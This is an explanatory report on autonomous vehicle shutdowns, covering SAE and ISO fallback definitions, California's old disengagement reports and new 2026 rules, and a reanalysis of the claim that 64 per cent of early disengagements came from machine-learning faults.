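# Autonomous vehicle shutdowns and machine-learning errors: the incident data and the design of fallback behaviour

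## What a shutdown of a driving system is

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving a vehicle, within conditions set by its maker. Robotaxis use these systems, and so do the cars that companies test on public roads with a safety driver, a trained person who supervises from the driver's seat and can take over. A shutdown is any event in which the system stops driving, whether a person takes control or the vehicle halts and the system does not resume. Engineers and regulators study shutdowns because they are among the few visible signs of problems in software that companies mostly keep secret.

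The best-known finding about driving-system shutdowns concerns disengagements, or switches from automated to human control during a drive. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), attributed 64 per cent of the disengagements in Californian road tests between 2014 and 2016 to the cars' machine-learning systems. The meaning of that figure depends on which parts of a driving system learn from data and which events count as a disengagement.

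### From the sensors to the brakes

A self-driving car's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) deliver new data many times a second. In the classical design, as described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), the data pass through four stages of software in sequence. Perception detects and classifies objects, marks out the drivable surface and estimates where other road users are and how fast they are moving. If a woman is standing at the kerb by a zebra crossing with no traffic lights, perception might give her the label "pedestrian", a position at the edge of the road and a speed of zero. Prediction forecasts where each road user will go over the next several seconds, including whether she will wait or walk. Planning uses that forecast to compute a path and a speed for the car, and control converts the plan into commands for the steering, throttle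 and brakes.

Each stage works from the output of the one before it, so an error in one stage can cause errors in the next. If perception labels the woman a signpost, prediction will forecast no movement, and the car will drive on even if the planner works correctly. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists such compounding errors as one weakness of the modular design.

Perception is nearly always machine-learned, with neural networks trained on large collections of camera images and lidar scans. Prediction usually is too, and recent forecasting models use neural networks to process maps and the past movements of road users. Planning is harder to classify. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), path planning in modular systems still rests mainly on hand-written rules, while behaviour planning, which covers choices such as whether to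 yield, often uses Markov decision processes, a mathematical method for choosing actions when their outcomes are uncertain. *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025) lists other classical methods still in use. One is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the car ahead. Another is model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best course for the next short period and carries out only the first part. Engineers specify these methods by hand rather than training them. In hybrid planners, a neural network proposes points for the car to pass through and a conventional optimiser refines them.

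Some systems have no such stages to inspect. *MoDitector* (2025) contrasts the modular systems Apollo and Autoware with Openpilot, which it describes as a single deep-learning model that takes in sensor data and outputs driving commands. Almost any driving error in such a system is therefore a machine-learning error.

The manufacturers in the Californian data had not disclosed their architectures, so Banerjee and colleagues drew up a generic one from technical documents and put every planner fault in a category called "ML/Design". That category could include conventional programming errors, such as a badly written rule about yielding. Their headline mentions only machine learning, so a reader who takes it literally will count some of these errors as failures of learned models, though nobody outside the companies can say how many.

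### Who has to step in

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The important difference between the levels for shutdowns is who performs the fallback, the response when the system can no longer drive as intended.

At Level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver watches the road constantly and takes over immediately when necessary. At Level 3 the system does all the driving. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must remain able to respond to a takeover request, which J3016 calls a "request to intervene". The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing one. At Level 4 the system performs the fallback itself, and the people on board are passengers. SAE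 reserves the term "automated driving system" for Level 3 and above.

An SAE level describes what the maker intends the finished product to do. SAE states explicitly that a Level 4 system does not drop to a lower level because a safety driver sits in the car during tests. Banerjee and colleagues nevertheless treat the Californian test cars as Level 3 because a human served as the fallback. That label looks wrong for any company that was building a driverless service.

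A Level 3 owner need not supervise the system, but a safety driver must. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which accompanies the state's 2026 rules, says the test driver is expected to monitor the surroundings, the vehicle's responses and the driving system, and to be able to perform the fallback immediately. A person with those duties will probably intervene earlier and more often than an owner who is reading. Disengagements in testing are therefore weak evidence about how well ordinary owners would handle a takeover request.

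### When the trip cannot go on

J3016 gives two reasons for a fallback. One is a system failure, which is a malfunction in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle that prevents reliable driving. The other is an exit from the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the system was designed for, such as types of road, speeds, weather, time of day and the presence of lane markings. The limits of the domain can be unclear. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 3 motorway system that requires visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they have faded. It continues for a while by using a digital map and the car ahead. It prompts the person to take over only later, when the lines disappear for longer.

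A person who performs the fallback may keep driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, but a system that performs it can only do the latter. SAE defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The remaining risk need not be the lowest possible. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, the car may stop in its lane, stop on the shoulder, or return to the depot.

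J3016 has no entry for the driving that leads there. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard on exactly this subject, defines a minimal risk manoeuvre as what the automated driving system does, during the fallback, to attain the minimal risk condition. ISO adds limits that help in deciding what counts as a shutdown:

- The manoeuvre is a last resort, and once it has begun the system cannot return to normal driving automatically.
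- A temporary stop inside the design domain is not a minimal risk manoeuvre. A car that waits for the woman to cross has not shut down.
- Emergency braking for an obstacle is not one either, since it belongs to normal driving.
- The aim is the safest achievable stop, which is seldom the quickest, and the car may break a traffic rule on the way, for instance by stopping in its lane.

A driving system that is incapacitated, for example by a complete loss of power, cannot perform any manoeuvre. For this case, J3016 and the ISO standard describe a failure mitigation strategy, a separate vehicle function that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path. The same function may act when a Level 3 user keeps ignoring a takeover request. To the driver behind, this stop looks much the same as a minimal risk condition in a traffic lane.

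The terminology is still changing. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulatory archive GlobalAutoRegs lists an amendment from the May 2026 drafting that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", a more modest and arguably more accurate phrase.

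### Three forms of shutdown

The simplest kind of shutdown is a manual disengagement, in which a person takes over unprompted. For example, a Nissan test report from May 2016, reproduced by Banerjee and colleagues, records that the car did not detect the vehicle ahead and that the driver resumed manual control.

In an automatic disengagement, the system starts the switch to manual control. A Volkswagen entry from November 2014 in the same collection contains little more than a takeover request and the words "watchdog error". A watchdog is a timer that raises an alarm when software fails to send a signal in time. California's reporting rules long counted any deactivation of the automated mode as a disengagement, including precautionary ones.

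The vehicle can also stop by itself. When nobody on board can drive, this is the only shutdown immediately available, although a person elsewhere may be able to help. In an example from SAE International, a Level 4 vehicle stops before an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the system to proceed, while the system does the driving throughout. If such advice is not enough, the car stays in the road until someone drives it away, in person or remotely. This is called an immobilization, a term the California DMV now applies only to vehicles operating without a driver.

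One incident can involve more than one form of shutdown, as when the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request and the car then stops. When a person is at the wheel, the risk is mostly in the seconds of the handover, while the risk from an empty car depends on where it has stopped and for how long.

### Wrong decisions and late ones

Suppose the car is travelling at 40 km/h, about 11 metres per second, and the woman steps off the kerb when it is 30 metres away. The perception stage detects her at once, but the prediction stage forecasts that she will stop after one step and let the car pass, so the planner maintains the car's speed. This is a poor decision, in which every stage has delivered on time but the output is wrong.

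Now suppose the car predicts her movement correctly and the planner orders it to brake, but the command reaches the brakes two seconds after her first step. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would have had almost 28 metres left and could have stopped short of her by braking gently, at about 2.2 m/s². The decision to brake is correct but untimely, because after two seconds the car has less than 8 metres left and needs about 8 m/s², which is near the limit of ordinary tyres on dry asphalt.

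Better training data may fix a bad forecast but will not help an overloaded processor. Delay can also be a weakness of the learned model, which may need many camera frames before it classifies an object as a pedestrian.

Test records rarely distinguish between these cases. Banerjee and colleagues use a single fault type, "incorrect/untimely inference", for both perception and planning. They also describe a case from Mountain View in which a pedestrian started crossing in front of a Waymo prototype. The car's software decided to yield, but the car did not stop. The safety driver took control as a precaution, and a car changing lanes behind the prototype hit it from the rear. The stock descriptions available in Waymo's log included "incorrect behavior prediction", which would mean the software made a poor decision. The researchers blamed a perception system that had not kept up with the scene,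 so on their account the decision was late.

### What a shutdown can be worth

At the invented crossing, a safety driver brakes because she sees that the car is not slowing for the woman. She has caught a fault, and the log shows one disengagement. Another day she brakes because the car begins to slow later than she would have, but a replay in simulation shows that it would have stopped comfortably. This second disengagement was a nuisance, with no fault behind it, yet its log entry may be identical to the first.

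Other shutdowns create a new danger. A driverless car that detects a sensor fault and halts on a crossing has reached a stable, stopped state, but pedestrians must now walk around it, where drivers in the next lane cannot see them. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), argued that SAE's definition is too lenient about such stops. If a minimal risk condition is whatever stop a system can manage, then any system that reliably stops somewhere qualifies as Level 4. He proposed distinguishing the condition the system can attain from the condition that should be expected of a working system in that vehicle on that road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may be the only option, and the two conditions are then the same. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may also be the best the system can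 do, because it cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. But the car could still have reached the shoulder, so by Smith's standard the driving system has failed. SAE's text does not make this distinction, but it is a sensible one to apply to robotaxis that block a road.

Some errors lead to no shutdown. Suppose the prediction component misjudges the woman again, but this time the safety driver is glancing at a mirror. She sees the car and steps back, and it passes at full speed. Because no component registered a fault and nobody touched the wheel, the test record includes the miles from this drive but no disengagement.

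## How shutdowns are counted and how often they occur

For more than a decade, the main public record of shutdowns came from California. Companies testing automated vehicles there reported their disengagements every year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which published the reports. The DMV replaced this system with several new counts in April 2026. Banerjee and colleagues took their disengagements from the old reports, so the meaning of their 64 per cent depends partly on what companies had to report and what they could leave out.

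### What California counted

California's legislature opened public roads to automated test cars in 2012. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, the DMV issued rules for tests with a driver in 2014 and for tests without one in April 2018. Holders of either testing permit had to file an annual report of the miles their cars had driven in automated mode, the disengagements and the reasons for them. The reporting year ran from 1 December to 30 November, so the 2025 reports cover the period from December 2024.

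The regulation defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the automated mode that followed a detected failure of the technology, or that happened because "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the safety driver to take manual control immediately. For a car with nobody at the wheel, a deactivation counted when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

This wording is narrower than the California DMV's later description of the reports. In 2026, when explaining why it was dropping them, the DMV said they covered any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". Suppose a safety driver takes the wheel to let a fire engine through, although the car would probably have managed. She has deactivated the system, but safe operation may not have required it. One company could reasonably read the rule as covering this event and report it, while another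 could reasonably omit it.

A great deal of driving never entered the count at all. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the press release for the 2025 reports, gives these exclusions:

- tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation;
- systems below SAE Level 3;
- driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers.

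General Motors gave up its Cruise robotaxis but still uses their technology to improve Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system for private cars. The company had to consider whether a test driver's takeover of a Cruise car was reportable, but nobody has to tell the DMV when an owner takes over from Super Cruise.

The exclusion of deployed vehicles matters most. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly paper, and carried passengers for 32.3 million of them. Its disengagement figures for 2025 cover about 3.3 million miles. The disengagement reports did not include a Waymo taxi that stalled during a paid trip, so they left out paid driverless service just as the public began to depend on it. The reports covered only testing, which is where a company would try new software or unfamiliar streets, so Waymo's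 published rate is a poor guide to how often its taxis stop.

### The published rates

The earliest row in the table below comes from Banerjee and colleagues. The others come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, in which the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog interprets the DMV's data. Nuro develops driving systems and is a partner in Uber's planned robotaxi service, which Consumer Watchdog opposes. Zoox, like Waymo, tests robotaxis.

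| Reporting period | Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | All in the study | 1,116,605 | 5,328 | 210 | 4.77 |
| 2024 | Nuro | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 | 0.49 |
| 2025 | Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 1.55 |
| 2025 | Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 0.05 |
| 2025 | Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 0.02 |

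Banerjee and colleagues give an average of 262 miles per disengagement for 2014 to 2016, but dividing total miles by total disengagements gives 210. The figures differ because they calculate an average for each car and then take the mean of those averages. Suppose one car drives 1,000 miles with ten disengagements and another drives 1,000 miles with two. Together they average one disengagement per 167 miles. But the first car averages 100 miles per disengagement and the second 500, and the mean of those is 300. Both methods are valid, but only dividing the totals gives the rate for the whole fleet.

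Waymo, Zoox and Nuro together averaged one disengagement per 10,772 miles in 2025, about fifty times the distance in the early data. Some of that increase is surely progress, but the comparison is imperfect because the companies, roads and cars are different.

The disengagements in the combined figure are also unevenly distributed among the companies. Nuro drove about 3 per cent of the three companies' miles but had 56 per cent of their disengagements. Statistics on the causes of disengagements in a given year therefore mainly describe the companies that disengage most often, which may be those with the least mature systems. The 64 per cent figure may be distorted in the same way.

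Small counts make some of these rates uncertain. Zoox had only 20 disengagements. If they occurred independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate runs from about one per 39,000 miles to one per 99,000. Waymo's interval is much narrower, from roughly one per 17,000 miles to one per 22,000. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two companies, though different routes or reporting habits could.

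Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles between human takeovers, which Consumer Watchdog's headline misread as meaning that they could not go 700 miles without human intervention. If takeovers occurred at random, about a third of all 700-mile stretches would have had none. Since 2024, Nuro's disengagement rate has roughly tripled while its mileage has fallen by a quarter, and the change is far too large to be chance. The totals alone do not show whether the software got worse or the company tested it in harder places.

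The statewide test mileage reported by permit holders also fell from 9,068,861 miles for 2023 to 4,498,066 for 2024, then rose to more than 9 million for 2025. Cruise lost its driverless permits after a serious crash in October 2023, which probably accounts for part of the fall. According to the California State Assembly paper, 4.192 million of the 2025 miles had no driver on board. The Waymo, Zoox and Nuro miles in the table add up to 4.7 million, close to the number of miles driven with someone on board, so the 2025 rates probably describe drives with a safety driver.

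### How one system can have four different rates

A disengagement rate depends on the system, but also on where the company tests it, how its safety drivers behave and what its engineers decide to report. An invented example shows how large these effects can be.

A company drives 10,000 test miles a month with software that never changes. The software makes a mistake that requires a takeover once every 5,000 miles on suburban roads and once every 500 miles downtown, where there are more cyclists and double-parked vans.

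In January the company tests only in the suburbs and has two disengagements. In February it moves half of its driving downtown and has one disengagement in the suburbs and ten downtown. In March it keeps the same routes but tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and they now make two precautionary takeovers for every necessary one. In April the drivers carry on as before, but the engineers replay each takeover in simulation and report only the three in which the car would have hit something.

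| Month | What changed | Reported disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Suburban roads only | 2 | 5,000 |
| February | Half the miles downtown | 11 | 909 |
| March | More cautious safety drivers | 33 | 303 |
| April | Only simulated collisions reported | 3 | 3,333 |

The system was the same throughout, but an outsider with only the last column would conclude that it became sixteen times worse by March and then improved elevenfold. The April filter would have been hard to defend under the old definition, since safe operation can require a takeover even when no collision would have followed. But the company itself had to judge what safe operation required, and a reader of the totals could not see how it had done so.

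The March figure is the worst of the four, although the company was testing most carefully that month. The most serious problem with using the rate as a score is that more careful testing can make it worse. A company can quickly improve its rate by telling safety drivers to wait a little longer before they intervene, but the wait makes the test more dangerous for everyone on the road. Companies face some pressure to do this when investors and journalists treat the rate as a ranking, even if no company ever gives the instruction openly.

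The California DMV warned that it had not designed the reports to compare companies. Consumer Watchdog's release does so anyway, understandably, since the reports present several companies' results in the same units.

### The case for and against the old reports

By 2020, dissatisfaction with the reports was common, as reflected in the title of Hawkins's article, *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*. Hawkins also called them a reminder of how few ways there were to measure the success of autonomous vehicles. The reports had many faults, but dropping them without a replacement would have left the public with less information.

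The objection that companies might have to overreport routine deactivations unrelated to safety came up again when the California DMV consulted on its new rules in 2025. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* attributes the complaint to unnamed "stakeholders", but companies had the most to gain from the change because the burden described fell on them.

The complaint has some merit, because a disengagement count gives every event the same weight. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car struck a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down, according to the California State Assembly paper. In a simple total, that shutdown would count the same as a takeover on an empty street where nobody was in danger. Thousands of harmless entries can make the few important ones hard to find.

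People often can't tell at the time whether a takeover is harmless. Engineers can work it out afterwards from sensor logs and simulations, but outsiders can't, so if a rule lets companies discard harmless cases, outsiders have to trust the companies' judgment about which cases those are.

The written explanations were probably more useful than the rates. Banerjee and colleagues could attempt their analysis of machine-learning faults only because companies had to give a reason for each disengagement, even if only briefly. The record was also useful for following one company over time. For example, Nuro's worse rate in 2025 gives a regulator good reason to ask what changed, though it does not prove that the company's system was unsafe.

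California's DMV agreed with the critics, writing in its final explanation that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". That seems fair about rankings by miles per disengagement, but too harsh about the descriptions of disengagements.

### What replaced disengagements

The DMV adopted its new regulations on 28 April 2026. They also opened the state to automated heavy trucks and let the DMV restrict a company's fleet without suspending its permit, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The important change for shutdowns is that the events a company must report now depend on the vehicle. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, lists the events for each kind of vehicle as follows.

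| Permit | Shutdowns to report | Hard braking | Miles | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | System failures | Yes | Yes | Monthly |
| Testing without a driver | Immobilizations | Yes | Yes | Monthly |
| Deployment at Level 3 | System failures | No | Yes | Quarterly |
| Deployment at Level 4 or 5 | Immobilizations | No | Yes | Quarterly |

All permit holders must also report collisions, in the format that federal regulators use. Companies now have to report shutdowns of deployed vehicles, which closes the largest gap in the old system.

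**System failures.** The full term is "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the testing rules, follows SAE in defining this as a malfunction that prevents reliable driving "on a sustained basis", including situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". During tests, a company must report each time the safety driver took over, or performed the fallback, in response to such a failure. A similar duty applies to Level 3 cars in customers' hands, where the user who is ready to take over fills the safety driver's role.

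The word "malfunction" is hard to apply to prediction errors. Suppose the safety driver brakes at the zebra crossing because the prediction component has misjudged what the woman will do, even though the sensors are working and the software is running as designed. This was a disengagement under the old definition, because safe operation required the driver to take control. Under the new one, a cautious company would probably report it as degraded performance. Another company could argue that a single bad forecast is not a malfunction and did not stop the system from driving reliably on a sustained basis.

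The DMV's published reasons do not settle the question. If companies choose the narrow reading, the new count will capture broken hardware and crashed software more than mistaken models, and it will be less useful than the old one for judging machine learning. The prescribed categories of cause will not help much either. A company must describe the type of software or hardware issue, or refer to conditions such as weather, construction, lost communication or the actions of other road users. The regulation does not require companies to say whether a software issue arose in perception, prediction or planning, or whether the system or the driver started the handover.

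The new rule is stricter in one respect, because companies must report every system failure regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened next. They could no longer use the April filter in the invented example.

**Immobilizations.** In law, a vehicle immobilization is a stop "on a public road in an active travel lane" by a vehicle operating without a driver. The vehicle must be unable to continue the driving task. It must also need someone to retrieve it, or need a human to drive it, either at the scene or remotely. Every part of this definition narrows the count:

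- A driverless car that detects a fault and parks on the shoulder is not immobilized, because it has left the travel lane.
- A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on by itself is not immobilized either, however long the queue behind it.
- The same goes for the car in SAE's empty-bag example, which continues on a remote assistant's advice.

The definition therefore excludes many stoppages that other drivers would notice. The reporting rules are less consistent about remote help. They list a command from a remote assistant as one way a vehicle may have left the lane, even though a remote assistant by definition does not drive. A company could reasonably report or omit such cases, so companies may again interpret the rules differently, this time over remote help.

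Companies must supply much better details than before. For each immobilization during testing, they report the time, place and speed limit, how many minutes passed before a person drove the vehicle, what else they tried first and how the vehicle left the lane. They also report whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station, interfered with an emergency scene or stood on railway tracks, and whether several of the company's vehicles blocked a lane within 50 metres of one another. The California DMV's form also has room for a narrative. Makers of privately owned vehicles for non-commercial use may leave out the time, the place and the vehicle's identity.

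Companies must report hard braking by the driving system on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph (56 km/h). Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h) and decelerates at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. The rule does not cover braking by the safety driver, and a hard stop is not in itself a shutdown. These reports may still reveal more about perception than any of the others, because companies must state what kind of object the system perceived when it braked. One permitted answer is "no recognized object", and a cluster of those answers would suggest that the cars were braking for things that weren't there.

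The speed-limit condition for reporting excludes many city streets. In the hypothetical crossing example, the car that reacted two seconds late had to brake at about 8 m/s² from 40 km/h. That is well above the braking threshold for a report, but nobody would have to report it on a street with a 25 mph limit.

Testing companies report the miles each vehicle drove in automated mode, separately for tests with and without a driver. Deployed fleets, including privately owned cars, now report their miles to the DMV too. These miles are needed to convert a count of immobilizations into a rate. A fleet that doubles its driving will probably have more stranded cars even if each car becomes somewhat more reliable.

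### The first returns under the new rules

Collision reporting began as soon as the DMV adopted the new reporting requirements, but the other duties took effect 120 days later, on 26 August 2026. Companies send most of the monthly reports on the first business day on or after the 15th of the following month, and the braking reports by the 30th. The first quarterly reports from deployed fleets were due by 30 September 2026.

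This timetable appears to leave a gap in the record. The last disengagement reports end on 30 November 2025, and the DMV dropped the requirement before the next annual set was complete. For nearly nine months, companies had no duty to publish any regular count of shutdowns. The DMV may still receive data for part of this period through permit applications. The deployment rules, in a separate document also titled California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, require an applicant to submit the previous 12 months of hard-braking events, along with system failures for a Level 3 vehicle or immobilizations for a Level 4 or 5 vehicle.

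Collision figures became public first. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), an article in the trucking press, cites a state dashboard that showed 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in 2026 as of 19 November. Comparable totals for immobilizations, system failures and hard braking are hard to find, if the DMV has released any. Without them, the 2025 disengagement reports are the most recent basis for a shutdown rate in California, but those reports exclude robotaxis.

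Other official records only partly fill the gap. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, collects crash reports from companies across the country. The California State Assembly paper counts 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. These reports show where automated vehicles operate, but they include a shutdown only if it accompanies a crash. According to the law firm Covington, the new rules leave in place the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies.

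Companies that develop heavy trucks can count up to 400,000 miles driven in other states towards each 500,000-mile testing requirement for a California deployment permit, provided they supply the corresponding reports. Those reports include the number of system failures and a full description of what contributed to each one. Outsiders may not see these details, because companies can redact confidential business information.

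Land Line reported that the DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 because its driverless cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The danger in such cases comes from a car that keeps driving when it should have stopped or turned away. If the car doesn't brake hard, hit anything or get stuck, the drive appears in the company's data only as miles driven.

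## How the figure of 64 per cent was reached

Banerjee and colleagues worked from the reports that companies had filed with the California DMV for September 2014 to November 2016. They had no access to the test cars, their code or their sensor recordings, so they inferred the faulty part of the driving system in each disengagement from the company's explanation. The 64 per cent is therefore a share of labels based on these written explanations, many of which were only a few words long.

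### From scanned pages to fault tags

The DMV released the reports as scanned documents, and each company used its own layout. The researchers converted the scans to text with Tesseract, a text-recognition program, and transcribed by hand the pages it could not read. They then put all the entries into a common format.

This step seems to have introduced only small errors. For example, the study has 123 Waymo disengagements for the second reporting year, while Waymo (2016) reported 124. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* takes its title from the total for that year, which is 146 higher than the study's. But the study assigns 135 of Cruise's disengagements to the first year, when Cruise did not yet have to file a report. Moving them to the second year reduces the gap to 11.

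The researchers next built what they call a failure dictionary. They went through the entries several times and collected phrases that pointed to a particular kind of fault. A program then compared each entry with the dictionary and chose the fault tag that shared the most keywords with the entry. If nothing matched, the entry received the tag "Unknown-T".

Finally, the researchers sorted the tags into categories with the help of their generic diagram of a driving system. "ML/Design" covers faults in perception, planning and control. "System" covers computer hardware and conventional software problems, such as crashes. Anything that fits neither is "Unknown-C". The paper includes four worked examples, shortened here:

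| Company and date | Company's explanation | Tag | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, January 2016 | A software module froze | Software | System |
| Nissan, May 2016 | The car didn't see the vehicle ahead | Recognition System | ML/Design |
| Waymo, May 2016 | A recklessly behaving road user | Environment | ML/Design |
| Volkswagen, November 2014 | Takeover request, watchdog error | Computer System | System |

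The Nissan entries are easy to classify, but the other two are harder. The Waymo entry describes another person's behaviour and mentions no fault in the car. The Volkswagen entry doesn't quite fit the researchers' definitions, which place watchdog errors under a different tag, "Hang/Crash". Both tags belong to the System category, so the mismatch doesn't affect the 64 per cent figure. The researchers checked the dictionary by hand but don't report an error rate for the tags, such as how often a human reader would have chosen a different one.

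### The sum behind the figure

Banerjee and colleagues publish the causes of disengagements as percentages for each company. Multiplying these by the company's total number of disengagements gives almost exact whole numbers, so we can recover the counts. The table below is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Company | Disengagements | Perception | Planning and control | System | Unknown | ML/Design share |
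|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 572 | 287 | 215 | 70 | 0 | 88% |
| Nissan | 135 | 67 | 49 | 19 | 0 | 86% |
| Waymo | 464 | 248 | 47 | 169 | 0 | 64% |
| Volkswagen | 260 | 8 | 0 | 216 | 36 | 3% |
| All four | 1,431 | 610 | 311 | 474 | 36 | 64% |

Perception, planning and control together account for 921 of the 1,431 disengagements, or 64.4 per cent. The researchers very probably reached their figure this way, although the percentages do not match exactly. They attribute about 44 per cent to perception and 20 per cent to planning and control in their text, whereas the recovered counts give 43 and 22 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues put the total at 65 per cent in the slides for a talk on the study.

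The four companies in the table account for only 27 per cent of the 5,324 disengagements in the statistical analysis, which left out four disengagements from Ford and BMW because those companies reported so few. The other 3,893 came from Bosch (2,067), Mercedes-Benz (1,360), Cruise (284) and Tesla (182). The researchers said they set Tesla aside because their method had left 98 per cent of its entries unclassified. Bosch, Mercedes-Benz and Cruise have no row in the paper's table of causes.

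The most likely reason is that their reports gave too little detail to classify. According to ITS International (2016), a trade magazine that summarised the first year's reports, Bosch described all its disengagements as "planned technology tests". Mercedes-Benz attributed most of its own to drivers who were uncomfortable with the software's behaviour, and neither explanation identifies a component.

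The paper's abstract claims that machine learning was the primary cause of 64 per cent "of all disengagements", but the researchers identified it as the primary cause in 921 of 5,324 cases, or 17 per cent. If every unclassified disengagement was also a machine-learning fault, the share would be 91 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but the published causes alone are not enough to narrow the range.

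The label "planned" is a poor reason to exclude Bosch's and Cruise's disengagements. Banerjee and colleagues believed that the companies had planned the tests but that the disengagements had occurred naturally. The DMV asked every company whether its disengagements resulted from planned tests. Waymo answered that all of its disengagements had occurred during planned testing, yet the study records none of them as planned. The label seems to depend mostly on how each company understood the question.

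### One average, four very different companies

Only one of the four companies, Waymo, had a share near 64 per cent. Delphi's and Nissan's shares were far higher, and Volkswagen's was far lower. Without Volkswagen, the combined share rises to 78 per cent.

Pooling also skews the average towards Delphi, which contributed 40 per cent of the classified disengagements from less than 2 per cent of the four companies' miles. Waymo drove 96 per cent of the miles but contributed 32 per cent of the disengagements. Waymo's row alone is therefore a better guide to what usually went wrong, per mile driven, in Californian test cars in those years.

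The differences between companies may reflect how they wrote their reports as much as how their cars performed. The robotics news site Robohub noted that Delphi listed real causes and that Nissan was very detailed, while others were less so. Delphi and Nissan also have the highest machine-learning shares. Volkswagen, by contrast, attributed its first-year disengagements to watchdog errors or to "basic vehicle requirements" that the car had not met, according to ITS International. A watchdog error doesn't identify which process failed or why, so Volkswagen's 3 per cent is weak evidence that its learned components worked well.

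### What counts as a machine-learning fault

The ML/Design category is broader than its name suggests. It includes failures to recognise the surroundings, failures by the planner to anticipate another driver, wrong decisions by the controller, and situations the car was not designed to handle. It also includes sudden external changes, such as construction zones, emergency vehicles and accidents. In a footnote, Banerjee and colleagues justify counting external causes, including rain and sun glare, as perception faults on the grounds that the car has to interpret its environment from sensor data.

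That argument works for a construction zone that the car failed to detect. It is weaker for reckless road users. Suppose a driver runs a red light in front of a test car. The car detects him and begins to brake, but the safety driver brakes too because she isn't sure the car will stop in time. Waymo's stock phrase about a recklessly behaving road user would fit this event, and the study would count it as a machine-learning fault even though every learned component had worked.

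Waymo's reporting practice makes such cases less common than they might appear. The company told its safety drivers to take control whenever they had any doubt, then replayed their takeovers in a simulator to determine which mattered for safety. According to *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016), Google, Waymo's predecessor, reported 69 driver takeovers in the first year. Google concluded that 13 would have ended in a collision and that the other 56 were also critical to safety, for reasons such as yielding properly to pedestrians. A takeover attributed to another driver's recklessness was therefore more likely to involve a real shortcoming in the car than one would assume from the wording.

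It is possible to estimate how much these external causes matter, at least for Waymo, because the company used a fixed list of causes. Waymo gave this breakdown for its 124 disengagements in the second year:

- software discrepancy: 51
- unwanted manoeuvre of the vehicle: 30
- perception discrepancy: 20
- recklessly behaving road user: 10
- incorrect prediction of other road users' behaviour: 6
- construction zones, emergency vehicles and debris: 2 each
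- weather: 1

Waymo had 295 disengagements over both years from causes other than software and hardware discrepancies, exactly the number of Waymo disengagements in the study's ML/Design category. The researchers evidently treated all those causes as machine learning or design. Of the 295, 57 involved reckless road users, weather, construction, emergency vehicles or debris. Removing those 57 from the category lowers Waymo's share from 64 to 51 per cent, but the share for all four companies falls only to 60 per cent.

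The category looks better supported in Delphi's case. According to ITS International, 212 of the company's roughly 397 disengagements in the first year arose from difficulty making out road markings or traffic lights. These are clearly perception problems, whether or not Delphi used machine learning for the task.

How planning faults are classified has a larger effect. The category contains 311 planning and control faults, and some of the planners involved were probably hand-written. If all of them were, only the 610 perception faults would remain, or 43 per cent of the total. This figure still assumes that every company used machine learning for all of its perception.

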